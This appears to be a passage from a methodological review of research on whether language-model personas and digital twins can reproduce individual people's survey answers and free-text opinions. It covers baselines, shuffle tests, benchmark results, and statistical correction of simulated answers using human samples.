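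In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built personas of people in a long-running Dutch household panel, using their background details and their answers before 2023, to predict the same people's later answers. On the panel's regular questions, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no information about the person. The best combination of persona and model, which also retrieved the person's most relevant earlier answers, matched 53.6%. The personas improved the overall distributions of answers much more, reducing their distance from the human distributions by more than 40%.

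Accuracy was highest on questions where most people agree and for respondents with common patterns of answers. A model that mostly predicts typical answers would produce this result. This may also help explain why Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for political moderates. If moderates' answers are closer to the average, the twins could match them more often without capturing any more about them as individuals. Jia and colleagues also sorted the real and the simulated respondents into groups with similar answers, and the two groupings had little in common. They did not compare the personas with a baseline that always guesses the most common human answer, so it is unclear whether 53.6% would beat it.

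### Baselines that only compare wording

Some correct predictions need no understanding of the person's views, because one survey question often nearly repeats another. Anyone who agrees that "self-driving cars would be useful to me" will probably agree that "self-driving cars would help me in daily life". Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, tested how well wording alone predicts answers. Their baseline turns each possible answer into a sentence, such as "I agree that" followed by the statement, then picks the answer whose embedding is most similar to something the respondent has already said.

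They compared two versions of this baseline with Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small on two surveys. In each, the models and the baselines saw 20%, 50% or 80% of a person's answers and predicted the rest. On a survey about self-driving cars, all three language models beat both baselines every time. On a survey about light electric vehicles such as e-scooters, the results were closer:

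| Share of answers known | Language models that clearly beat both baselines |
|---|---|
| 20% | None |
| 50% | Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna |
| 80% | Gemini 3.7 Flash |

Given about four of a person's answers, the language models predicted that person's views of light electric vehicles about as well as a method that compares sentences. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl note that the self-driving survey's data is public and may have been in the models' training text, while the light electric vehicle data is not public. Self-driving is also a much more heavily studied topic. Part of the models' advantage on that survey may come from predicting how people generally answer such questions. The agreement score, a version of Cohen's kappa, was calculated over all the questions together, so predicting each question's average answer correctly also raised it.

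A similar baseline for claims is to score sentences from the persona as if they were simulated claims. If the person said in an interview that "people who live in the centre get a raw deal", that sentence may already score well against R2, the exemption for residents. A simulation has to score higher than this baseline to show that the model inferred anything.

### Controls for sets of claims

A set of claims has no item mean, because researchers can't average claims such as "Residents should be exempt" and "The charge will hurt shops". But the controls used for survey answers have close equivalents for claims, which researchers can compute with the same extraction and matching as the main score.

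The equivalent of the item-mean baseline is a typical person's list of claims. One way to get it is to take the participant whose claims best match everyone else's on average, and score that list against each other participant's. The list should contain as many claims as the simulations do, because the number of claims affects the score. If there is no human sample, the model's answer without a persona can serve as the control. This control is less demanding because it tests only whether the persona added something, but even a generic guess can be hard to beat. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that the combined answers of 996 simulated individuals were about three times as far from the human distribution as a single guess made without any persona. Prolific sells access to human participants, so it has an interest in the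 result.

For the shuffle test, the researcher scores every simulation against every person's stated claims on the same question. With invented soft F1 scores, the result might look like this:

| | Ana's claims | Ben's claims | Cara's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation of Ana | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Simulation of Ben | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Simulation of Cara | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The average score is 0.60 when simulations are compared with the right person and 0.50 when they are compared with the wrong person. Only the difference of 0.10 is evidence that the model's output was specific to the person it was simulating. Every simulation and every person counts equally in both averages, so the difference does not depend on some people being easier to match.

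Cara's claims are easy to match, perhaps because they are common. The simulation of Ana even scores higher against Cara's claims than against Ana's own. But Ana's claims match this simulation better than they match the other two, so the higher score against Cara's claims doesn't show that the simulation failed. Individual results should therefore be compared down the columns.

In practice, a simulation of the wrong person could also score very high. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* based each simulated user on a real Amazon reviewer's history. The simulated users' preferences had cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.99 with one another, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 among matched real users. If simulations are that similar, a simulation of someone else will match a person's real views almost as well as a simulation of that person.

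The shuffle test sets a low standard, though. In Ahn and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 passed it easily but explained only 4.4% of the variance in individual deviations, so the size of the difference matters more than its statistical significance. A simulation can also pass by using only the person's party or age. Swapping claims only between people of the same party and similar age would test whether the simulation captures anything else about the person.

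In the retest, the same people answer the same open question again a few weeks later, and the researcher extracts claims from both answers and matches them. The score will probably be well below 1, because people bring up different points on different days even when their views have not changed. Even the annotators in the Czech and Slovak study, who were reading the same text, agreed on only about half. As with survey answers, a simulation can score above the retest.

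Suppose that the typical list scores 0.55 on average and the retest scores 0.75. The simulations' 0.60 is then 80% of the retest score, which sounds impressive, but they close only a quarter of the gap between the typical list and the retest:

(0.60 − 0.55) ÷ (0.75 − 0.55) = 0.25

Asking people whether they accept the simulated claims also requires a control. In the earlier example, the person accepted three of the four simulated claims (S2, S3 and S4), for a precision of 0.75. Suppose the researcher also shows the four claims to other residents, and 50% accept S1, 80% accept S2, 90% accept S3 and 60% accept S4. On average, these residents accept 70% of the claims, so the simulation did only 5 percentage points better for this person than for the average resident. The claim about public services (S3) adds little to this difference because almost everyone accepts it. The claim about harm to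 shops (S4) adds the most because this person accepts it although many residents reject it.

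## What comparisons with people's own words have found

Most tests so far have used survey answers, where the person and the model choose from the same options. Simulated claims are usually meant to replace something a person would have written or said freely, so a closer test is to give both the same prompt and compare the two texts. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *HUMANLM*, collecting about 216,000 responses by 26,000 people into a benchmark called Humanual and training a simulator, HumanLM, to reproduce them.

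### HumanLM and Humanual

The responses in Humanual are public comments, book reviews, emails and messages to chatbots. The simulator sees what the person was responding to, such as a news video or a blog post, and a profile of the person. A language model writes the profile from up to 20 of the person's earliest responses, covering their interests, values, writing style and any demographic details they mentioned. (The chatbot messages have no profiles, because the data do not reliably identify who wrote them.)

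Models trained to imitate people's text tend to learn habits such as using emojis rather than the opinions behind the text. So Wu and colleagues also rewarded HumanLM for describing six things about each response, including the person's beliefs, values and stance. They built HumanLM from Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

To score a simulated response, an LLM judge picks out one to three key points in the real one and rates how well the simulation matches each, from 0 to 1. The average is the coverage. The judge then sets a penalty, also from 0 to 1, for anything irrelevant, unsupported or contradictory that the simulation adds:

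score = coverage − penalty (or 0 if the penalty is larger)

Suppose the key points of the driving-charge comment are R1 to R3, and the simulated response contains S1 to S4. The judge might give R1 a match of 1, R2 a match of 0 because S1 contradicts it, and R3 a match of 0.5 because the response mentions public services but not buses. Coverage is then 0.5. Subtracting a penalty of 0.4 for S1's contradiction and the extra point about shops leaves a score of 0.1, or 10%. One-to-one matching gave the same claims an F1 of 0.51, even with the contradictory pair set to 0. The judge's score is lower partly because the contradiction lowers it twice, by reducing coverage and by adding to the penalty.

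The table compares HumanLM with the model it started from. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of HumanLM's responses and those of the real responses.

| Kind of response | Untrained model's score | HumanLM's score | HumanLM's cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments on personal disputes | 18.7% | 25.6% | 0.46 |
| Amazon book reviews | 13.6% | 18.5% | 0.57 |
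| Comments on political blog posts | 10.1% | 12.6% | 0.41 |
| YouTube comments on news videos | 5.7% | 9.6% | 0.41 |
| Work emails | 4.8% | 6.7% | 0.44 |
| Messages to chatbots | 3.9% | 6.1% | 0.46 |
| Average | 9.5% | 13.2% | 0.46 |

Cosine similarity doesn't detect most of the differences the judge found. HumanLM's comments on personal disputes and its messages to chatbots have the same average cosine similarity to the real ones, but the judge scored the comments four times as high.

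Wu and colleagues also trained a version of the model in the usual way, to reproduce the real responses word for word. It averaged 6.5%, below the untrained model's average. Models trained this way captured people's tone, but their responses were often too long and frequently took the opposite side from the real person.

A separate score for stance comes closer to comparing claims. HumanLM's stance score was 49.9% on personal disputes, 22.7% on political blog posts and 14.1% on news videos, while the untrained model scored 38.8%, 20.4% and 10.3%. Training therefore raised the score by 11.1 points on personal disputes but by only 2.3 points on political blog posts.

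Wu and colleagues did not measure how well people reproduce their own responses, so these scores can't be compared with a human ceiling. A person's second attempt at the same response could score far below 100%, especially on YouTube comments, which average about 35 tokens. The 13.2% therefore understates how close the simulator came to the best achievable score.

### Why people rated the simulator more highly

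Wu and colleagues also tested HumanLM on 111 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The participants answered questions about their values and how they communicate, and their answers provided the profile. Each then read a Reddit post, wrote a reply of at least 40 words and compared it with three simulated replies shown in random order. HumanLM wrote one of these, and two models without its special training wrote the others.

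HumanLM's reply was the closest match for 41.4% of participants, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two replies. According to the paper's introduction, 55.9% of participants called HumanLM's reply "mostly similar" or "nearly identical" to their own, compared with 45.0% for the better of the other two. The results section gives HumanLM's figure as 68.6% and doesn't explain the difference.

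The participants' ratings and the judge's average score of 13.2% can both be correct, though even the lower figure seems hard to reconcile with that average. The participants rated overall resemblance, while the judge subtracted points for every addition or contradiction. The person who commented on the driving charge might well call the simulated response "mostly similar", since both texts support the charge and spending the money on something public, but the judge would still give it about 10%.

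People may also count a point they agree with as a similarity, even if they hadn't made it themselves. The judge is given only what the person wrote, so it would penalize the same point. The participants' ratings therefore partly measure what they endorse, while the benchmark measures what they volunteered.

The posts were also easier, as all came from the Reddit forum on personal disputes, where HumanLM had its highest benchmark score. In one, a father asks whether he was wrong to cancel a family holiday after his stepdaughters hid his daughter's passport so that she would stay behind and babysit. Most readers would probably take his side, and so would most simulations of them, whatever the profile contained. The study did not show participants a reply simulated for someone else, so we can't tell how much of the similarity depended on using the participant's own profile. All three models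 had that profile, so HumanLM's lead over the other two shows only that its training helped.

Some participants may have used a chatbot to write their replies. *A Penny for Your Prompts* used signs such as pasted text to estimate how often survey participants do this. In mid-2025 the estimate was under 10% on the recruitment platform Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk. The samples were small, and the researchers could not confirm who had used a model. Wu and colleagues asked participants not to copy and paste from other websites, but they describe no check for chatbot use. If many participants did use one, their study partly compared one model's writing with another's, which would make the ratings too high.

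### Later simulators

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals*, trained a model to forecast prices on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, by reasoning about how various groups would react to the news. The model never trained on any individual's responses. The training raised its score on the political part of Humanual from 2.4% to 3.4%. The best competing method that had not trained on Humanual scored 2.9%, and a model trained on Humanual itself scored 5.3%.

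These figures can't be compared with HumanLM's original 12.6% on political posts, because Zhao and colleagues used a smaller base model and a different judge. In their comparison, learning from real people's comments worked better than learning from markets, but even the best simulator missed nearly everything the judge looked for.

One response to such low scores is that matching a person's actual reply is the wrong target. The same person could reply to a post in many ways, so a simulated reply can differ from the real one without misrepresenting them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, therefore rewarded their simulator when a judge found its text hard to tell from the real user's. They then showed people a user's past messages with two replies, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real.

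In conversations with a chatbot, people picked the simulated message over the real one 57% of the time, so it seemed more genuine. On Reddit, they picked it 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. When the simulator was trained to match content, as in HumanLM, people picked its messages 50% and 52% of the time in the two settings.

The simulated messages were convincing, but their content differed from that of the real replies. On a similarity score modelled on Humanual's, one version of the new simulator averaged 4.7% for chatbot conversations and 3.3% for Reddit. When Wang and colleagues gave the simulator only a written summary of the user, its text seemed about as human as when it had the user's past messages, but it matched the content of the real replies less well. Predicting what someone will say apparently takes more of their own words than sounding like them does.

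The real reply is only one of many the user might have written, but a judge's inability to tell two replies apart does not show that the user would accept both. Wang and colleagues did not ask the users, and the people who compared the replies knew the users only from a few past messages.

### Imitations of politicians and other public figures

Judges often already know something about a public figure, which should make false claims about that person easier to notice. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the British study mentioned at the start, tested this with the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. It uses 520 answers that 112 panellists gave to audience questions in 2020 and 2021. GPT-4 Turbo answered the same questions while impersonating the same panellists,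 with the first paragraph of each panellist's Wikipedia article as the persona.

A cross-section of 948 British adults, who believed that all the answers were real, rated them on authenticity (how likely it was that the named speaker had really given the answer), coherence (its logical flow) and relevance (how well it addressed the question). The imitations scored higher than the real answers on all three.

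On an effect-size scale where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum, the advantage in authenticity was 0.55 when participants saw a single answer, 0.25 when they saw a single answer with the speaker's biography, and 0.28 when they saw the real and imitated answers side by side. The advantages in coherence and relevance were larger, at about 0.8, as might be expected given that the panellists were speaking live and had little time to prepare.

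Participants did not accept every answer as authentic, since they rated real answers clearly lower when Herbold and colleagues attributed them to a randomly chosen panellist instead of the correct speaker. This control resembles a shuffle test, but it tests whether an answer fits the speaker's public image, and an answer can do that without being the speaker's view.

The participants who saw both answers also judged whether the two had the same content. They found about half of the pairs dissimilar and about a third similar. Herbold and colleagues then examined 50 of the 255 dissimilar pairs themselves:

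| What the two answers did | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both answered and took the same position, with different arguments | 16 |
| Both answered a question that called for no position | 5 |
| Only the imitation answered the question | 14 |
| Only the real speaker answered the question | 2 |
| Both answered and took different positions | 13 |

The researchers estimate that about 13% of all the imitations take a different position from the real speaker, based on the 13 pairs where the positions differed. This estimate assumes that the positions match in every pair that participants found similar, and it counts the imitation as correct whenever a speaker dodged the question. Among the 29 pairs where both the speaker and the imitation took a position, 13 (45%) disagreed, but these were all pairs that participants had already found dissimilar.

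The 14 questions that only the imitation answered are a problem for any comparison with stated claims. A politician who avoids a question about tax makes no claim about it, even if they hold a firm view. The imitation may have guessed that view correctly or invented one, and we can't tell which from the transcript. Either way, it failed to predict that the politician would avoid the question.

How authentic an imitation seemed was almost unrelated to whether its content matched the real answer (a correlation of −0.16). Participants could compare an answer only with their impression of the speaker, and language models can predict such impressions well. *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (Cao and Kosinski, 2024) compared GPT-4's personality ratings of 226 public figures with the average ratings from 600 people and found correlations of 0.76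 to 0.87. A model that predicts these impressions can write what the public expects a politician to say. If the politician disagrees with their party on one issue, the imitation may sound more authentic than the real answer because it fits those expectations better.

The imitations also differed from the real answers in ways that participants did not seem to notice. Phrases such as "I think" were common in the real answers but rare in the imitations. The imitations repeated many more of the question's words, which can inflate the embedding similarity of two answers even when they take opposite sides.

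GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and a persona based on one Wikipedia paragraph contains little information. A current model given a politician's speeches and voting record would probably match more of their positions. But it would probably also sound more authentic, so researchers still could not use authenticity ratings to tell which positions were right.

### Simulated Reddit users in the 2016 election

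*How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* is one of the few studies of free text that compared simulations with other people as well as with the person simulated. It covered 387 users of a Reddit forum that supported Donald Trump and 100 users of one that supported Hillary Clinton. GPT-4 received each user's comments from 2015 and wrote replies in place of more than 10,000 comments that these users posted in 2016.

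To compare the simulated users with the real ones, the researchers averaged the embeddings of each user's real comments, and separately those of the simulated ones. They then counted how many simulated users were more similar to their real counterparts than each of two baselines:

- the average similarity when simulated and real users are paired at random across the whole dataset
- the average similarity between that particular simulated user and all the real users

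The second baseline is fairer to the individual, because some simulated users write in a way that resembles everyone. But both baselines are easy to beat, since about half of the simulations would be above average even if they had no relation to the people they were based on.

A larger share of simulated users generally beat the baselines when GPT-4 received the real comment history or no history at all than when the researchers replaced the history with an invented comment for or against the candidate. GPT-4 did about as well with no information about the user, so most of the similarity cannot have come from knowing the user. It probably came from the discussions, because each simulated comment replied to the same post as the real one, while a randomly chosen user had usually commented on something else. A better control would compare each simulated comment with other people's comments in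 the same thread.

The embeddings also depended more on who had written the text than on whom it was meant to represent. Real comments from the two forums formed one cluster, well apart from all the simulated comments, although the two groups of users supported opposing candidates. A real Trump supporter's comments were therefore closer to a real Clinton supporter's than to GPT-4's imitation of the Trump supporter. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings correctly recognized about 99% of the real users. Distances between these embeddings would thus measure style more than political views.

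GPT-4's simulated comments also almost never criticized the forum's candidate. In the real users' histories, 22.3% in the Trump forum were critical of Trump and 11.0% in the Clinton forum were critical of Clinton. Even when the researchers gave GPT-4 an invented comment attacking the candidate, fewer than 30% of its replies were critical. When the invented comment praised the candidate, more than half of the replies were supportive. GPT-4 itself classified all the comments, so the exact percentages may be off, but the difference is large.

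Wang and Siu's simulated office workers had the same bias. They almost never rejected the audio tool, which many of the real workers did not want. In a consultation on the driving charge, this bias would mainly leave out people who object to what most others in the discussion support, and a council needs to hear from them.

### Comparing one model with another

When several models attribute the same claims to a person, whether their agreement is evidence for those claims depends on why the models agree.

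Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, compared models with a person and with one another on a task that did not involve opinions. Four models answered questions about how a published computer simulation of shop staff had used its data. A person had already answered 39 of these questions. The researchers calculated the cosine similarity of the answers to each question. They also had one model, DeepSeek, answer all the questions eight times.

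| Answers compared | All questions | "What" questions | "Why" questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person and a model | 0.497 | 0.515 | 0.420 |
| Two different models | 0.586 | 0.666 | 0.474 |
| The same model twice | 0.664 | 0.750 | 0.551 |

The models' answers were closer to one another's than to the person's. The gap is slightly larger than it looks, because the average for pairs of models includes five questions that the person did not answer and on which the models agreed less than usual. Without those questions, the average for pairs of models rises to about 0.60.

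Siebers and Frantz attribute most of the gap to style, since the person wrote short, informal notes and the models wrote longer, more formal answers. The gap therefore doesn't show that the models agreed on the facts and the person disagreed. For example, the person and DeepSeek both indicated that one question did not apply, but they worded this so differently that the similarity was low. The study also can't show how similar two people's answers would have been, because it covered only one person and one document.

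On questions about what the original researchers had done, two models' answers were 0.15 closer to each other than a model's answer was to the person's. On questions about why the researchers had made a choice, the gap was only 0.05. Models that read the same document find the same facts in it, but reasons require more interpretation. Opinions probably do too, so models may agree less on a person's claims than on facts.

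The study also includes a disagreement in which DeepSeek was probably right. The person said the shop simulation was meant for prediction, while DeepSeek said it was meant for explanation and description, and quoted the document in support. Siebers and Frantz judge DeepSeek's answer to be correct. A document can show that someone is wrong about a question like this. But the standard for what a resident thinks of the driving charge is the resident's own answer, however many models give a different one.

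In one chatbot conversation reported by Wang and colleagues, the real user changed the subject, but GPT-5, a large Qwen model and the researchers' trained simulators all wrote messages that stayed on the old one. Several of these messages were similar in content, so a researcher comparing only the models would have found good agreement, even though none of the messages matched what the user wrote.

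The different people a model simulates can also be too similar to one another. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Xiao and others, in which simulated people with distinct profiles still converged on a narrow range of behaviour. *A Penny for Your Prompts* cites earlier research that found model-written survey answers to be less diverse and more positive than people's. Its own model-written answers about drones contained more themes than the human ones, but extra themes in each answer add little variety to a survey if the answers all repeat the same themes.

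### What agreement among models can show

Agreement is good evidence when the sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose five models each have a 60% chance of being right about whether a resident supports the charge. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time. If all five make the same errors, the vote is always unanimous but is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single model.

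When Bang and colleagues and Barrie and Cerina tested models that simulated people's opinions, the models made those opinions fit together too neatly. This suggests that different models share the same errors. Models with this tendency would all predict, for example, that a Green voter who drives to work supports the charge. They would agree most strongly about the people whose party is the most misleading guide to their views.

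Models may agree because they share a default, which a researcher can check for by running the same models without a persona. If the claim that drivers should pay still appears in their output, it is a shared default, and its appearance in the simulation of Ana is not evidence about her. The claim may still help a council anticipate a common argument.

If the models make the claim only when given Ana's persona, they are at least responding to the same information about her. But they may all be applying the same stereotype. Changing one detail at a time, such as her party or job, would show which detail produces the claim, but not whether that detail influences Ana's own view.

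Disagreement among models may be more useful than agreement. Siebers and Frantz suggest that when a model's answers vary between runs, the document may be vague on that point, so a person should check it. Similarly, if some models have Ana supporting an exemption for residents and others have her opposing it, the persona probably doesn't contain enough information to decide, and the researcher should ask her. The researcher should ask her even when the models agree, because they would also agree if the only thing they had used about her was her party.

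## Whether a human sample can make simulated opinions usable

If a researcher has to ask Ana anyway, there is little point in simulating her. But a council that only wants to know how many residents support the driving charge could simulate thousands of residents, ask a few hundred real ones, and use the differences between the real and simulated answers to correct the simulated total. The simulations would not need to be accurate, because the council could use the human sample to measure their error.

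### Correcting an average

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. According to *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026), it builds on older survey methods that combine a human sample with a model's predictions. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give its simplest form:

corrected average = average simulated answer over many people + average of (real answer − simulated answer) in the human sample

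Suppose the council simulates 10,000 residents, and 70% of the simulations support the charge. It also surveys 200 residents chosen at random and simulates those same 200. Of the real people, 57% support the charge, compared with 68% of their simulations. The simulations overstate support in this sample by 11 points, so the corrected estimate for all residents is 70 − 11, or 59%.

The model's overall bias cancels out. If it had overstated support by another 10 points, the two simulated figures would be 80% and 78%, and the estimate would still be 59%.

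The estimate differs from the survey's 57% because the 200 simulations were slightly less favourable than the 10,000. This suggests that the survey happened to include a few too many of the kinds of people who oppose the charge, and the method adjusts for that. The simulations contribute only this adjustment, which helps only if they separate likely supporters from likely opponents.

### How much human data the simulations save

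If the simulations are weak, the adjustment should have less weight:

corrected average = average real answer + w × (average simulated answer over many people − average simulated answer in the human sample)

A weight w of 1 gives the first formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulations. With unlimited simulations, the only random error left comes from the human sample:

variance of the estimate = variance of (real answer − w × simulated answer) ÷ n

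Here n is the number of people surveyed. Let s be the standard deviation of the real answers, t that of the simulated ones, and r the correlation between the two across people. The variance on the right is then s² − 2wrst + w²t², which is smallest when w = rs ÷ t. Putting that weight into the formula gives:

smallest variance = (s² ÷ n) × (1 − r²)

The variance of the human survey alone is s² ÷ n, so adding the simulations reduces the human sample needed for the same precision by a fraction r². The reduction is 4% with a correlation of 0.2 and 49% with a correlation of 0.7.

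Wang and colleagues point out in their study of digital twins that the weight matters a great deal. The table shows how many people a corrected survey would need to be as precise as an ordinary survey of 1,000, assuming the simulated answers vary as much as the real ones.

| Correlation across people | People needed with the best weight | People needed with a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 960 | 1,600 |
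| 0.5 | 750 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 510 | 600 |

At a correlation of 0.2, giving the simulations full weight makes the survey much less precise than ignoring them. The benefit also depends on how many people are simulated. With n people in the survey and N simulated people outside it, the share saved is r² ÷ (1 + n/N), so simulating only n extra people halves the benefit.

Researchers have mostly measured correlations near the low end. The average correlation of 0.197 that Peng and colleagues found for digital twins would reduce the human sample needed by about 4%.

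### What the tests found

Wang and colleagues tested whether digital twins could rescue a study that had recruited only 90% of the people it planned to. To make up a shortfall, the correlation has to satisfy:

r² > 1 − (people surveyed ÷ people planned)

Making up a 10% shortfall therefore requires a correlation above about 0.32. The researchers used 12 classic experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data, each comparing people's answers to two versions of a question. A twin helps only if it predicts who will answer above or below the average for their own version. The highest correlation was 0.26, and at the studies' actual sizes the twins did not make up the shortfall in any of the 500 trials run for each experiment.

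A close match on the average result did not make the simulated twins more useful. In one experiment on how framing affects people's choices, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among their twins. But the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was 0.003, so using those twins would barely reduce the number of human participants needed. In the experiment with the highest correlation, the twins' effect went in the wrong direction.

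The researchers then studied how much Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility, a topic that should suit simulation better. Of the six models they tried, GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, 0.222. The largest reduction in variance was 6.9%, even when the researchers used the full human sample to set the weight.

Wei and Zhu's test covered 83 questions on opinions and health from two American surveys, with census data on more than three million people as the larger pool. They measured the effective sample size, the number of people an ordinary survey would need to be equally precise. The best language model raised it by an average of less than 3% in each survey, while conventional statistical models trained on people's answers raised it by about 7% to 12%.

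The language models tested, such as GPT-5-mini, were given only demographic facts and are well behind the current best. Language models have an advantage on new questions, because a statistical model has no answers to learn from. GPT-5-mini predicted how people rate their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 people's answers. A new driving charge is a similar case, though age and income probably predict someone's health better than their view of road pricing.

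Earlier studies found somewhat larger gains. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes one that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The effective sample size rose to at most 11,275, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human decisions. Another study found a gain of up to 14%. Hullman and colleagues attribute the modest gains partly to people's inconsistency, which better models could not predict.

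### The conditions for using it

Hullman and colleagues describe two ways to defend a simulation. In the first, researchers show that simulated answers resemble human ones in one study, then use them without correction in another. This is valid only under two conditions. The model must not have seen the questions in training, or its success may not carry over to new ones. Its errors must also not change the estimate, and high accuracy does not guarantee that. In one demonstration, labels that were 90% accurate gave an estimate about 30% off because the errors were related to the variable under study. Checking the second condition requires the human answers that the simulation was supposed to replace.

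Correcting simulated opinions with a human sample requires less. The people surveyed and the people simulated must represent the same population, and the model's training data must not include the answers used for the correction. The sample must also be large enough to measure the gap between human and simulated answers reliably. Wang and colleagues add that researchers should decide in advance what they want to estimate, and should include anyone whose answers helped choose or tune the simulation when calculating its cost.

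The first of these requirements is easy to break. If keen cyclists are more likely to answer the council's survey, the correction will pull the estimate towards their views, because prediction-powered inference removes the model's bias but not the survey's.

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) finds no universal threshold for how many people are enough, because the number depends on the question, the subgroup and how much answers vary, among other things. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the remaining uncertainty depends on how much the gap between real and simulated answers varies from person to person, so a survey with several questions should put more people on the questions where that gap varies most. Hullman and colleagues question whether the model is needed, since a human sample large enough to measure the model's error may already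 be large enough to answer the question without it.

### Individuals and subgroups

The correction is an average, so it can't correct an individual simulation. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, the simulations rate the driving charge 10 points too high on average, and the simulation of Ana gives it 70. Subtracting 10 leaves 60, but her own first answer was 35. The remaining 25-point error is specific to Ana, and the council could find it only by asking her. With yes-or-no answers, the council would learn that its simulations contain 11 too many supporters in every 100, but not which simulations are wrong.

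Subgroups have the same problem on a smaller scale. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tested a simulated poll for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. They took 1,000 people from American census records and used about 15,000 survey interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology and past vote. GPT-5.4 then gave the probability of each possible answer to 16 political questions.

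The simulated percentages were off by an average of 6.6 points. The error was only about 2 points for approval of President Trump and voting intention for Congress, close to the difference you'd see if you repeated a real poll. It was 12.8 points for how much people had heard about the American strikes on Venezuela.

| Group | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.6 |
| Independents | 10.4 |
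| Republicans | 11.7 |
| Democrats | 13.8 |

Larger errors within each party partly cancel in the overall figure. Here the simulated parties were too similar, with both too close to an even split, whereas Bang and colleagues and Barrie and Cerina found simulated opinions too closely tied to party. The method may explain the difference. Separate statistical models assigned party, ideology and past vote, so some simulated Democrats probably received an ideology or past vote that few real Democrats have.

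Simulating 5,000 people instead of 500 reduced the overall error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because the error came from the simulation and not from chance. A human sample could correct it, but applying the same correction to everyone would leave the estimates for the parties wrong. Wei and Zhu warn that each group needs its own check, and that the correction becomes unreliable when a group has few real respondents. If only 15 of the 200 people surveyed live in the centre, the council would have only 15 answers to correct its estimate for the people the exemption would affect.

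### Correcting counts of free-text claims

So far, every answer has been a number or a choice. To apply the correction to free text, a researcher has to convert each comment into a number or a choice, for example by recording whether it contains a particular claim. The council could then estimate the share of residents who would volunteer S4, "The charge will hurt shops".

Suppose 200 residents write comments, and human coders find S4 in 24 of them, or 12%. The claim appears in 40% of the simulations of those residents and in 42% of 10,000 other simulations. If the simulations get full weight, the corrected share is 42 + (12 − 40), or 14%. If they are poor at predicting who mentions shops and get a weight of only 0.2, the corrected share is 12 + 0.2 × 2, or 12.4%, close to the human figure.

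People have to code the real comments, because any mistakes there go straight into the estimate. Software can code the simulated ones, even badly, as long as it treats both sets of simulations the same way, because its mistakes become part of the gap that the correction removes.

The coding also has to match what the council wants to know. The 12% is the share who make the claim unprompted. To estimate how many endorse it, the council would have to show S4 to both the 200 residents and the simulations and ask whether they agree.

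A rare claim, such as one that 1% of residents raise unprompted, will appear in about two of 200 comments, which is too few to measure the gap. If no simulation ever makes the claim, the simulated figures are all zero and the estimate is just the human share, so the correction does no harm but the simulations add nothing.

The same mathematics is more promising when the model reads real comments instead of inventing them. Hullman and colleagues note that prediction may help more with labelling text than with forecasting behaviour, because people agree more about what a text contains. Suppose 5,000 residents comment, a model codes all the comments for S4, and people code 300 of them. If the model's coding correlates at 0.9 with the human coding, the estimate is about as precise as one from 1,260 hand-coded comments. Generative social choice has the same advantage, since its statements start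 from what participants wrote.

### Checks that need little or no human data

Before paying for a human sample, a researcher can look for signs that a simulation isn't worth correcting. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) propose three tests for this in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* They tried the tests on models that took the role of a man or a woman and rated how much various claims would harm particular groups if the claims were false.

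The first test is logical consistency. When a model gives the average person's opinion, the answer should lie between its answers for men and for women. The researchers calculate where it falls:

position = (average person's rating − women's rating) ÷ (men's rating − women's rating)

The result should be between 0 and 1. If the model has women rate a claim 5 and men 3, an average of 4.5 gives 0.25, which is plausible. An average of 5.5 gives −0.25, which is impossible if the other two ratings are right. Only 20% of the 64 combinations of model, prompt and topic passed. Some may have failed because the model, when asked for a neutral view, gave an impartial judgment instead of an average. The researchers tried four wordings to reduce that risk.

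The second test, stability, is whether the same prompt gives similar results after a minor update to the model. Across three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the simulated men's ratings of claims about Black Americans rose by 2.05 points. Even ratings of harmless claims such as "A circle is round" changed significantly.

The third test compares the output with what informed people already expect. Men and women should not differ over whether "A circle is round" is harmful, but they should differ over claims about abortion. Each of the following five models met only one of these expectations. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Amazon's Titan produced a difference on both, while GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral Large produced no significant difference on either.

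This third test needs no survey, but it helped identify models likely to make errors on other topics. When the researchers collected some human ratings, they found that models that had invented a difference over the harmless claims also tended to exaggerate differences elsewhere, and models that had missed the difference over abortion tended to understate differences on other divisive topics.

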